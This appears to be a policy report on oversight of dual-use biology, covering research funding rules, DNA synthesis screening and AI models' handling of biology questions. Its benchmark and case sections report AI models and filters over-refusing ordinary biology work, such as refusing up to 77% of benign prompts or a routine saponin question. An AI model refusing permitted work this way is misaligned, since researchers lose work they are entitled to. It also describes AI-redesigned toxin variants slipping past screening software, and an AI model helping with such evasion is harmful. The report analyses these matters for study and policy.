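The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive such money may still carry out similar research with private funding, but they must report it each year. The government says it will explore further rules for private research. The head of an agency can request a faster review, which should take no more than 30 days, for work that is critical to national security or required by a declared health or agricultural emergency.

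Computer work is exempt too, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A team could use federal money to design a more transmissible virus on a computer, and the policy would apply only when someone proposed to make it. This exemption protects ordinary modelling, but a detailed design could itself be a dual-use finding. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. The policy gives this group no power to stop a project.

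### A clear standard?

The U.S. Government argues that the policy replaces several "complex and subjective" ones with "a single, clear standard". Having one policy should help, since researchers previously had to work out which of several applied to them. But the most important decisions are still subjective. Two careful committees could agree on every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether the chance of an outbreak was substantial, much as the NSABB's members disagreed about Fouchier's virus.

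They could disagree about the benefits too. GAO interviewed eight experts on biosafety, biosecurity and biomedicine. Four thought that risky gain-of-function research had helped produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses, and the other four did not.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are so broad that shutting down the research in them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. The society represents scientists who could lose funding, but the tuberculosis projects show that its concern is realistic. Better facilities would reduce the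 risk of accidents but would do little to stop someone elsewhere from misusing a published method.

The amount of harmless work the policy stops will depend on how reviewers apply the second condition. If they require a plausible route from the experiment to serious harm, many of the paused tuberculosis projects could pass. If they treat any increase in drug resistance as serious, the policy will work much like the 2025 pause.

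By late 2026 there was little evidence either way. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180 days, which would run to January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until the agency had its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks policy changes for researchers, had entries up to 16 November and listed no such rules. By then, some projects suspended in July 2025 had been waiting about 16 months.

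### What each approach costs

With a list, a researcher can tell in advance whether a named agent is covered, an auditor can check the answer, and neither has to predict the future. But whoever writes the list has to anticipate the hazards, and the list of 15 agents left out both mousepox and the coronaviruses. Case-by-case judgment can deal with surprises, but it takes longer and is less predictable for researchers. The 2026 policy still depends on a list, but of outcomes instead of agents, so it covers more unforeseen hazards and also much more harmless work.

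Suppose researchers propose 1,000 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. A hundred of the projects, including six of the dangerous ones, match a list of hazards. Suppose also that reviewers recognise every dangerous project they see but wrongly stop 5% of the harmless ones. If they review only the listed projects, they stop six dangerous projects and about five harmless ones, and four dangerous projects go ahead. If they review all 1,000, they stop all 10 dangerous projects but also about 50 harmless ones, and they do ten times as much work.

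Reviewing everything is worthwhile if those four projects could start a pandemic, but not if the worst likely result is a minor laboratory infection. It also depends on having enough reviewers, because a shortage delays harmless projects, and the delay can do as much damage as a refusal.

Reviewers can keep much of a list's speed without letting everything unlisted through. They can use the list to decide how closely to examine each project, and spot-check the projects it would normally pass. The NIH proposed a version of this for laboratory safety in August 2026. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to all biological hazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research". Spot checks would also show how often the list was wrong. Reviewers could add entries if they kept finding dangerous projects that the list had missed, and remove a listed type of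 experiment if they almost never found a problem with it.

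## How does DNA synthesis screening divide the work between software and people?

Companies that make DNA to order already use a list of known hazards to decide how closely to examine each order. A customer uploads a sequence of the four chemical letters that make up DNA, and the company builds and ships the molecule. Software checks the order against the list, and people examine the orders it flags.

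DNA synthesis screening developed after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and industry. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to a common screening protocol. According to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), the protocol closely mirrors voluntary guidance from HHS, the federal health department.

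### One order, from upload to shipment

Suppose a university laboratory orders a 900-letter gene from the plague bacterium to make a protein for a diagnostic test. The supplier's software searches a database of known sequences for the closest match to each stretch of the order. It also translates the DNA into the protein it encodes, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

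HHS's 2023 guidance treats a stretch of DNA as a sequence of concern if its best match belongs to a regulated organism or toxin, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. The exception exists because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The anthrax bacterium copies its DNA with much the same machinery as ordinary soil bacteria, and flagging the genes for that machinery would delay a lot of routine biology. The software flags the plague order because its closest match is a gene that no harmless organism shares.

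A specialist then asks what the gene does. If it only helps the bacterium digest a sugar, the specialist may clear the order. If it helps the bacterium disable immune cells, the next step is to check the customer. According to a guide for equipment makers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), the buyer should show no red flags, belong to a legitimate institution and have a legitimate need for synthetic DNA.

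Software can do some of the customer check, such as confirming that a delivery address belongs to a university. A specialist can learn more by telephoning to ask what the gene is for, whether the laboratory's safety committee knows about the work, and whether the person named on the order placed it. Most researchers can answer in a minute or two and send a grant application or an earlier paper. If the answers are vague or keep changing, the specialist has evidence that could not have come from analyzing the sequence.

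The supplier then fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Because the specialist can accept a good explanation, the supplier can sell a plague gene to one customer and refuse it to another. If the supplier checked only the sequence, it would have to sell the gene to everybody or to nobody. AI companies try to solve the same problem with trusted access. The customer check is weakest against insiders, who have a real job and a believable reason for the order.

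Suppliers have published little about how many orders they flag, how long reviews take, what they cost or how many customers they turn away. Without those figures, nobody outside the industry can estimate how much harmless research the system delays. An invented example shows how staffing costs depend on the share of orders flagged. If a supplier receives 5,000 orders a week, its software flags 1% of them and each review takes 40 minutes, the reviews take about 33 hours, or most of one person's week. If a broader definition of concern raises the share to 4%, they take about 133 hours, which is full-time work for more than three people.

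AEI lists three free screening tools, including SecureDNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) argues that free, automated screening that keeps orders private could persuade governments to regulate, because regulation would no longer put their own companies at a competitive disadvantage. That seems right for the first check, but suppliers still have to pay people to review the orders it flags.

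Security is also a reason to keep some of the numbers private. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA security. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. A table of refusal rates by company would reduce that uncertainty. Figures pooled across the industry would avoid this problem and still show whether reviewers clear nearly all flagged orders or refuse many of them.

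### What counts as a sequence of concern

The software can flag only the sequences its definition covers, and specialists disagree about how much it should cover. The 2023 definition depends mainly on where a sequence comes from. This is fairly easy to program, because software can find a match to a regulated virus by searching a database. But many genes in dangerous microbes are harmless, and some sequences from unregulated organisms are dangerous.

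HHS acknowledged this. Its guidance recommends also treating sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity as sequences of concern, as soon as practical, even if they come from unregulated organisms. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026) objects that such wording leaves the decision to the supplier. Suppliers risk breaking the guidelines if they read "contribute" too narrowly and losing customers to competitors if they read it too broadly. The planner had the same problem with the word "shutdown" in a classification guide, but without the commercial pressure.

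A stricter standard also leads screening tools to produce conflicting results. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025) compared how several tools classified a set of test sequences from NIST, the federal standards agency. HHS's rule then covered stretches of 200 letters or more and recommended going down to 50 by 2026, and some tools had already moved towards the tighter rule. One of these classified a fragment of T7, a virus that infects only bacteria, differently from NIST because a 63-letter piece of it, translated into protein, matched part of the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and joint pain in people.

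A biologist would probably dismiss that match quickly. Chance alone rarely causes such flags, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters and two unrelated ones almost never match exactly. But the tools also count near matches, and a shorter stretch provides less context for telling a meaningful resemblance from a trivial one. Screening shorter stretches therefore catches more fragments of real hazards but also sends more orders like the T7 fragment to a person.

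One proposal is to judge a sequence by what published experiments show it can do. *Categorizing Sequences of Concern by Function* (2022) treats a sequence as concerning if moving it into another microbe makes that microbe more harmful to its host. The project behind the paper found thousands of microbial sequences that could reasonably be expected to do this. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* (2024) describes how the project records them. Each entry requires at least one publication linking that particular sequence to disease, and states how the sequence does harm, such as by damaging the host directly, evading immunity or helping the microbe invade cells.

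A flag from such a database also comes with a reason, such as that the gene helps the bacterium invade cells. The reviewer can raise this with the customer, and a customer with relevant knowledge can dispute it. Knowing only that the gene comes from a listed organism gives the reviewer much less information.

The size of the list depends on what counts as a demonstration. Researchers had shown the same function in a second microbe in only about 100 cases. For the rest, the evidence came from the original pathogen, and the project assumed that the function might survive a move to a similar microbe. The 2022 paper defends this by arguing that it would not be responsible to assume such sequences are harmless. That argument is a reasonable basis for flagging an order but only weakly supports refusing it.

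Published evidence also doesn't cover dangers nobody has discovered. The gene that made mousepox kill vaccinated mice came from mice, where it helps regulate the immune system. The 2022 paper cites it to show that some harmful effects depend on circumstances nobody can understand without experiments. A list of dangerous organisms would not include a mouse gene, and adding it now would flag many immunologists who order it for ordinary work. Screeners would need to know what the customer plans to put the gene in, which only the customer knows.

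The argument for screening more broadly is that waiting for published evidence is too slow once AI can design proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that predicts whether a sequence could carry out a hazardous function, even if it resembles nothing known. The number of possible proteins is vast, but physics and chemistry limit which of them work, and a model might learn those limits. The plan is to start with toxins, which the paper calls the easiest targets, and then move on to the more complicated ways in which pathogens cause disease.

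Predicted function could determine which orders a person reviews, because a false alarm would then lead only to a delay and a telephone call for the customer. Documented function is a better basis for refusing an order, because someone can check it. If a supplier refused orders based on a prediction, researchers would have no evidence to dispute.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

In 2023 nobody knew how many AI-designed proteins the existing screening software would miss. While preparing for a workshop that October, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to write alternative versions of ricin, a poison from castor beans. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies to check, and nearly all the sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop Greg McKelvey, who led on biosecurity at the National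 Security Council, held up their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

A larger study followed in October 2025, when Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. The team included people who build screening software or work for DNA suppliers. They used protein-design software to produce variants of known proteins of concern that had different sequences but might still do the same thing, and ran them through the screening tools as if they were orders. The team worked entirely on computers and used predictions to judge which variants were most likely to function.

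The screening tools missed thousands of variants, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. They checked for resemblance to known hazards, and the design software had removed much of that resemblance. The developers updated the tools and tested them again. The updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous variants, as Donlon reports for the trade site GlobalSpec.

Those figures could overstate or understate the remaining danger. Nobody had made the proteins, so some of the variants that escaped detection may not work, and anyone trying to misuse one would have to find out which did. But design software can easily produce many variants and keeps improving, and the 97% figure covers only variants from the tools of the time. A July 2026 follow-up by many of the same researchers discussed the general limits of screening by sequence.

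The study also shows a weakness in dividing the work this way, because specialists mainly see the orders that the software flags. Their knowledge of gene function doesn't help when a disguised sequence raises no flag. Checking every customer, including those whose orders look harmless, gives people a second chance to notice a problem, but with much less information.

Supporters of screening admit that it may not stay effective. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents may defeat many current protocols unless developers update them, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. The SecureDNA paper predicts that protein design will gradually weaken the SecureDNA system. Both teams have reasons to present screening favourably, which makes their admissions more convincing.

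### How the team withheld its own data

The study was itself dual-use. Developers of screening tools needed the variants and the method to test their software, but the same material would have helped someone trying to evade screening. Wittmann and colleagues fixed the tools first, then published the paper without the most sensitive data and code, which they placed with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that also maintains a free screening tool.

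Anyone who wants the material applies to IBBIS, whose experts check who the applicant is, where they work and what they plan to do. IBBIS sorts the material by hazard level, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The arrangement also allows for releasing material that no longer poses a risk.

No agency would run a scheme like this for the H5N1 papers in 2012. Wittmann and colleagues had an easier task because the people who most needed their data were a few software developers, many of whom had already worked on the study. Before publication, the team also settled who would decide on access and how the secrecy might end. The type H redaction had left both questions open.

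The arrangement gives IBBIS a good deal of discretion. An independent critic who doubts the 97% figure has to ask IBBIS for the data needed to check it, and Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, worked there. That is a reason for IBBIS to say how many applications it refuses and why, though it does little to justify putting the variants on the open internet.

### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening, known as NSTM-6. It came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 order, which told officials to revise or replace a 2024 framework. The policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, including through a subgrant, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members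 of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group.

To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 letters or more with a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also send test orders to check whether suppliers and screeners catch what they should, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

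This leaves less to suppliers' judgment, which should reduce the problem of vague definitions. But it has the weakness of a single automated reviewer, since a mistake in NIST's algorithm could affect every certified supplier at once.

Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were responsible for reporting suspicious orders. According to NTI, NSTM-6 also requires a verified screener to notify the FBI or another federal authority when it flags an order, while suppliers pass on any concerns they could not resolve. NIST has yet to standardise the timing and procedures. If a screener reports every flag immediately, the FBI could hear about the laboratory with the plague gene before anyone has called to ask what the gene is for. Fast reports could help investigators notice one person trying several suppliers, but they would be much less useful if most of them concerned ordinary research.

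The policy goes furthest with benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework covered their sale. Under NSTM-6, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. When a laboratory orders DNA by post, a supplier's employee can hold the parcel and call the laboratory. With a benchtop machine, a researcher who has a good explanation may have nobody to give it to unless the screener employs people to review refusals.

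A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. As in the July policy on pathogen research, the government can use the False Claims Act, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays reactions that *Science* gathered. Drew Endy of Stanford thought that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them. Monrad and colleagues share this worry because new techniques make it easier to assemble long sequences from short ones. They want screening to cover even shorter fragments,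 which would mean more flags for people to review.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to take back or exchange old ones but does not require this. Gronvall also noted that researchers can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy applies only in the United States. Foreign suppliers may follow it anyway if they want American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would.

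### Buyers without federal money

The largest gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Many suppliers serve both kinds of customer and may find it simpler to check everyone, but NSTM-6 does not require this. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy says officials should encourage screening for all orders but does not explain how. A would-be attacker is more likely than a university professor to be spending their own money, so the rule is strictest for the customers who were already easiest to check.

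Closing the gap requires a law. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on 29 January. The table compares the bill with the policy.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money and the suppliers they buy from | Every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
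| Who keeps the list of sequences | NIST | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting experts |
| How the government checks | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, with test orders at random intervals |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company |
| Revision | At least every four years | At least every two years |

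The Senate bill also addresses Esvelt's worry about split orders. Suppliers would send information about possible sequences of concern, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to a shared system that looks for pieces that could be combined into something dangerous. No single supplier's staff could do this, because they see only their own company's orders.

Two other provisions would help reviewers. Suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous results, and could give faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record. Faster reviews would save specialists a lot of time, but would also relax the check on insiders.

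A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce a new bill.

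Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that on 4 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and the leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The signatories have interests of their own. Manufacturers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same expense, and an AI company has less to fear from a bad answer by its model if someone else checks the DNA order needed to act on it. Neither interest makes the argument wrong, and the second helps explain why the check is useful.

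The Senate bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress every year on how the law was working, including how many suppliers had passed the government's checks. The report would not have to include how many orders those suppliers had flagged or how many customers they had refused.

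## How well do AI systems refuse dual-use questions now?

A DNA supplier can have a specialist call a customer, but AI companies receive far too many questions to do this, so software usually makes the whole decision to answer or refuse.

A refusal can come from the model's training or from a separate filter, called a classifier, which can stop the exchange before the model has processed the question. The classifier on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is a smaller AI system trained on a written set of rules, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When it detects a restricted biology request, it sends the question to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, so the user may still get an answer, though a weaker one.

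Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, which then sent biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often in Anthropic's own tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

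The 85% figure measures how much the filter changed, but not how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. In 2026, outside researchers published three tests intended to measure mistakes directly across many companies' models.

### Hazardous and harmless questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from 10 developers on 542 questions. The researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and several AI companies helped pay for the test. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and other experts had to agree on each one.

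The questions fall into three risk tiers. The highest has 249 questions on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to obtain a dangerous live pathogen. The middle tier has 149 on dual-use methods such as virus engineering. SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about these methods, but the general public should not. The lowest tier has 144 on ordinary biology and on safe topics close to the boundary, which models should answer for everyone. Each model gets one score for the share of the 398 questions in the top two tiers that it refuses, and another for the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answers.

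The share of hazardous questions refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. In a typical run, Sonnet 4.6 therefore answered about 14 hazardous questions and refused about 34 harmless ones. Most of its mistaken refusals concerned topics near the boundary between harmless and hazardous, so it was not refusing biology in general.

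Most models answered every question on one hazardous topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Questions on that topic made up more than 40% of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered. The developers may all have overlooked the topic, or they may have considered it and judged it safe. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because its answer key is based on the judgments of SecureBio's specialists, and expert reviewers often disagree about such cases.

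The scores also do not measure how much harm an answer could do. Three other AI models checked whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, but not whether it was accurate or useful. The test gives a model no information about who is asking, so a model that would refuse to answer a qualified virologist gets full credit on the middle tier, which makes up more than a third of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

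### Refusals before any reasoning

BioTIER consists of single questions, but researchers increasingly give AI agents whole tasks, with data files to analyse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could recognise danger in such work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 "Routine" tasks based on published research and 46 fictional "Red-Team" tasks in which the hazard becomes clear only after analysing the attached data. The team ran each task three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it.

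The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the legitimate work than of the hazardous work. Combinations that refused more of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the safeguards were reacting to words such as "pathogen", which were common in the Routine tasks, rather than to what the work would produce.

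Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The 4% may understate how often the model would decline without a filter, because the blocked tasks never reached it.

Wintermute and colleagues think agents would judge better if they could examine the biology first. When the team asked agents to decide whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok, a model from xAI, correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13%. But in one set-up GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of Routine tasks, compared with 4% when simply asked to do them. Asking the model to look for danger may have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general. The filters also stopped so many tasks that they left few of the agents' own decisions to study, and the team calls the result preliminary.

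A high refusal rate on the Routine tasks can be justified. Wintermute and colleagues chose these tasks because journals had published similar work, but work that editors accept can still carry risk. They argue that the right pattern of refusals depends on who uses the system, so a public chatbot should have different limits from a service for verified scientists.

### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

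*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is designed to expose models that refuse everything, which would look very safe on a test that counted only refusals. It has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same protein-design task for three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. If a model refuses only the last version, it is probably responding to the target rather than the task.

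The researchers subtract the share of benign prompts a model refuses from the share of dual-use prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, at 94.6%, but it scored 0.04 because it also refused nearly all the benign prompts. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by this score, at 0.79.

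On the same measure, Claude Opus 4.5 refused every dual-use prompt and 33% of the benign ones. Stricter safeguards in its successor, Opus 4.7, raised the refusal rate for benign prompts to 77%. They could not increase dual-use refusals on this test because Opus 4.5 already refused all of those prompts.

The table compares results for five models that Marshall et al. and Weidener et al. both tested in spring 2026. The models' developers have since released newer ones.

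| Model | BioTIER: hazardous refused | BioTIER: harmless refused | RefusalBench: dual-use refused | RefusalBench: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 21% | 100% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 2–5% | 82% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 2% or less | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 2% or less | 17% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Under 30% | 2% or less | 95% | 92% |

Only Grok gets similar results on both tests. Kimi looks permissive on one and almost unusable on the other. The type of question probably explains part of the gap, because BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be short and conceptual, while all of RefusalBench's prompts are requests for technical work. The two teams may also have reached the models through different services with different filters. A single score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a particular laboratory's questions.

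The tests also differ on which refusals are correct. RefusalBench counts it as correct to refuse a dual-use prompt for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin. BioSecBench-Refusal includes a Routine task for molecules that bind to cobra toxin, which the paper compares to developing antivenom, and counts a refusal as blocking legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues assign risk by rule, using official lists of dangerous organisms and a database's labels for toxins, so anyone can check their choices, but a rule based on the target treats making a poison and making its antidote the same way.

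Whether a model should refuse is less open to dispute for the separate set of 15 overtly harmful requests. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, but three refused only once in 75 attempts. Those three models' low scores on the main test therefore do not reflect a careful decision to help legitimate scientists.

### Changes after release

Companies can change a filter without releasing a new model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74% of hazardous questions, up from 46%. GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. All four models' scores on harmless questions barely changed.

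SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. Both changes came from the companies' filters. Most other models' results held steady.

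The improvement in Opus 5.5 shows that its earlier filter had blocked many harmless questions for almost no gain in safety. Even after the change, Opus 5.5 refused about 62 of the 144 harmless questions, while Sonnet 4.6 refused 34 in the spring. But Opus 5.5 let through about 4 hazardous questions, compared with 14 for Sonnet 4.6.

The test contains almost three hazardous questions for every harmless one, whereas real users ask far more harmless ones, so this trade may look more reasonable on the test than it would be in practice. Suppose people ask 1,000 harmless questions like those in the test for every hazardous one. Opus 5.5 would then refuse about 7,500 more harmless questions than Sonnet 4.6 for each additional hazardous question it refused. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an answer to a typical hazardous question could do. Answers from Opus 5.5 could do more harm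 because it is the more capable model.

### A blocked laboratory question

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work on molecular biology, described an ordinary case in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), on the blog bede.im. Quick wanted a report on how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps remove human DNA from patients' samples, and he asked why the method works best in very salty conditions. Laboratories remove this DNA because it can swamp the traces of the microbe they are looking for.

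Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick gave its report 75%. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro), also answered, and their reports scored between 60% and 85%. One of the two best reports cost five cents to produce, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's. Quick found the facts in all of them very accurate, though most repeated doubtful claims from the literature.

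This was one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. He asked it in September, before Anthropic relaxed the filter on Opus 5.5, so the model might answer now. But the refusal prevented nothing, since an older Anthropic model supplied the information. It somewhat inconvenienced Constantinides and Quick, who advise researchers to keep a second model ready for tasks that Claude refuses.

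### Who gets trusted access

AI companies' main remedy for mistaken refusals is trusted access for vetted users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one such programme, which is open only to organisations. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and whether the proposed research fits the organisation's mission.

The organisation must also have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. In return, its staff can use OpenAI's main models for approved purposes such as developing vaccines, diagnostics and treatments. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, requires a separate application. OpenAI can suspend anyone's access at its sole discretion. It acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special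 Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life scientists several Claude models with safeguards that allow more biology. One of them, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So Anthropic releases one model in two versions, much as the NSABB wanted the journals to do with the H5N1 papers. By default, it keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

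These checks favour large institutions. A university with a compliance office can name someone to oversee access and run background checks, but a two-person start-up would find this harder, and a scientist without an employer cannot apply to OpenAI's programme. Marshall and colleagues, who support giving verified researchers more access, also warn that users may share their credentials and that intentions are much harder to verify than identity.

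### Can knowing the user settle the question?

The case for trusted access is that no filter can tell a vaccine maker from a weapon maker if both ask the same question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes from five cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

The users in all five cases were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. One scientist's project would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Its grant application suggested civilians were behind the work, but a military institute was to carry it out. Another scientist planned to study how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. A third sought funding to find out how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences. That knowledge would be equally useful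 for weakening such a virus and for keeping it dangerous.

The other two cases involved toxins. One scientist was building a catalogue of venom molecules, along with software to improve them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, but some of the molecules could also paralyse. The other scientist was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

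Anthropic writes of these scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Withholding the names was fair to the scientists, but it means outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account. The company also has an interest in the conclusion because it runs a trusted access programme.

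The cases support the first half of Anthropic's argument, because a filter could not have told the painkiller project from a poison project by reading the questions. They are weaker evidence that knowing the user would have settled the matter. Anthropic's investigators could read grant applications and, in the bird-flu case, thousands of messages over several weeks. They often knew what kind of institution was involved, but they still could not establish what the scientists intended.

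Sometimes scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have given an honest but wrong answer if asked what an experiment was for.

Vetting a user also doesn't settle what other people might do with the user's results, since a trusted scientist can publish a dangerous finding in good faith. In the H5N1 dispute, the NSABB's members knew who Ron Fouchier was and had no need to doubt his motives, but they still disagreed about what others might do with his findings.

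Knowing the user's identity still helps in other ways. It excludes people who will not give their names, and it gives the company someone to call when a project changes direction. An institution that could lose its access also has a reason to supervise its staff. A DNA supplier gets the same benefits from checking its customers, and both kinds of check are weak against insiders.

Institutional ties are a poor substitute for evidence about a project. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking everyone at those institutions would stop that science along with the few worrying projects. In its five cases, Anthropic banned several accounts for breaking its location rules, which it could establish without proving that the users intended harm, which it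 was unable to do. The same rule would bar a scientist in the same country who was working on a harmless vaccine project.

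## What changes when software makes the judgment?

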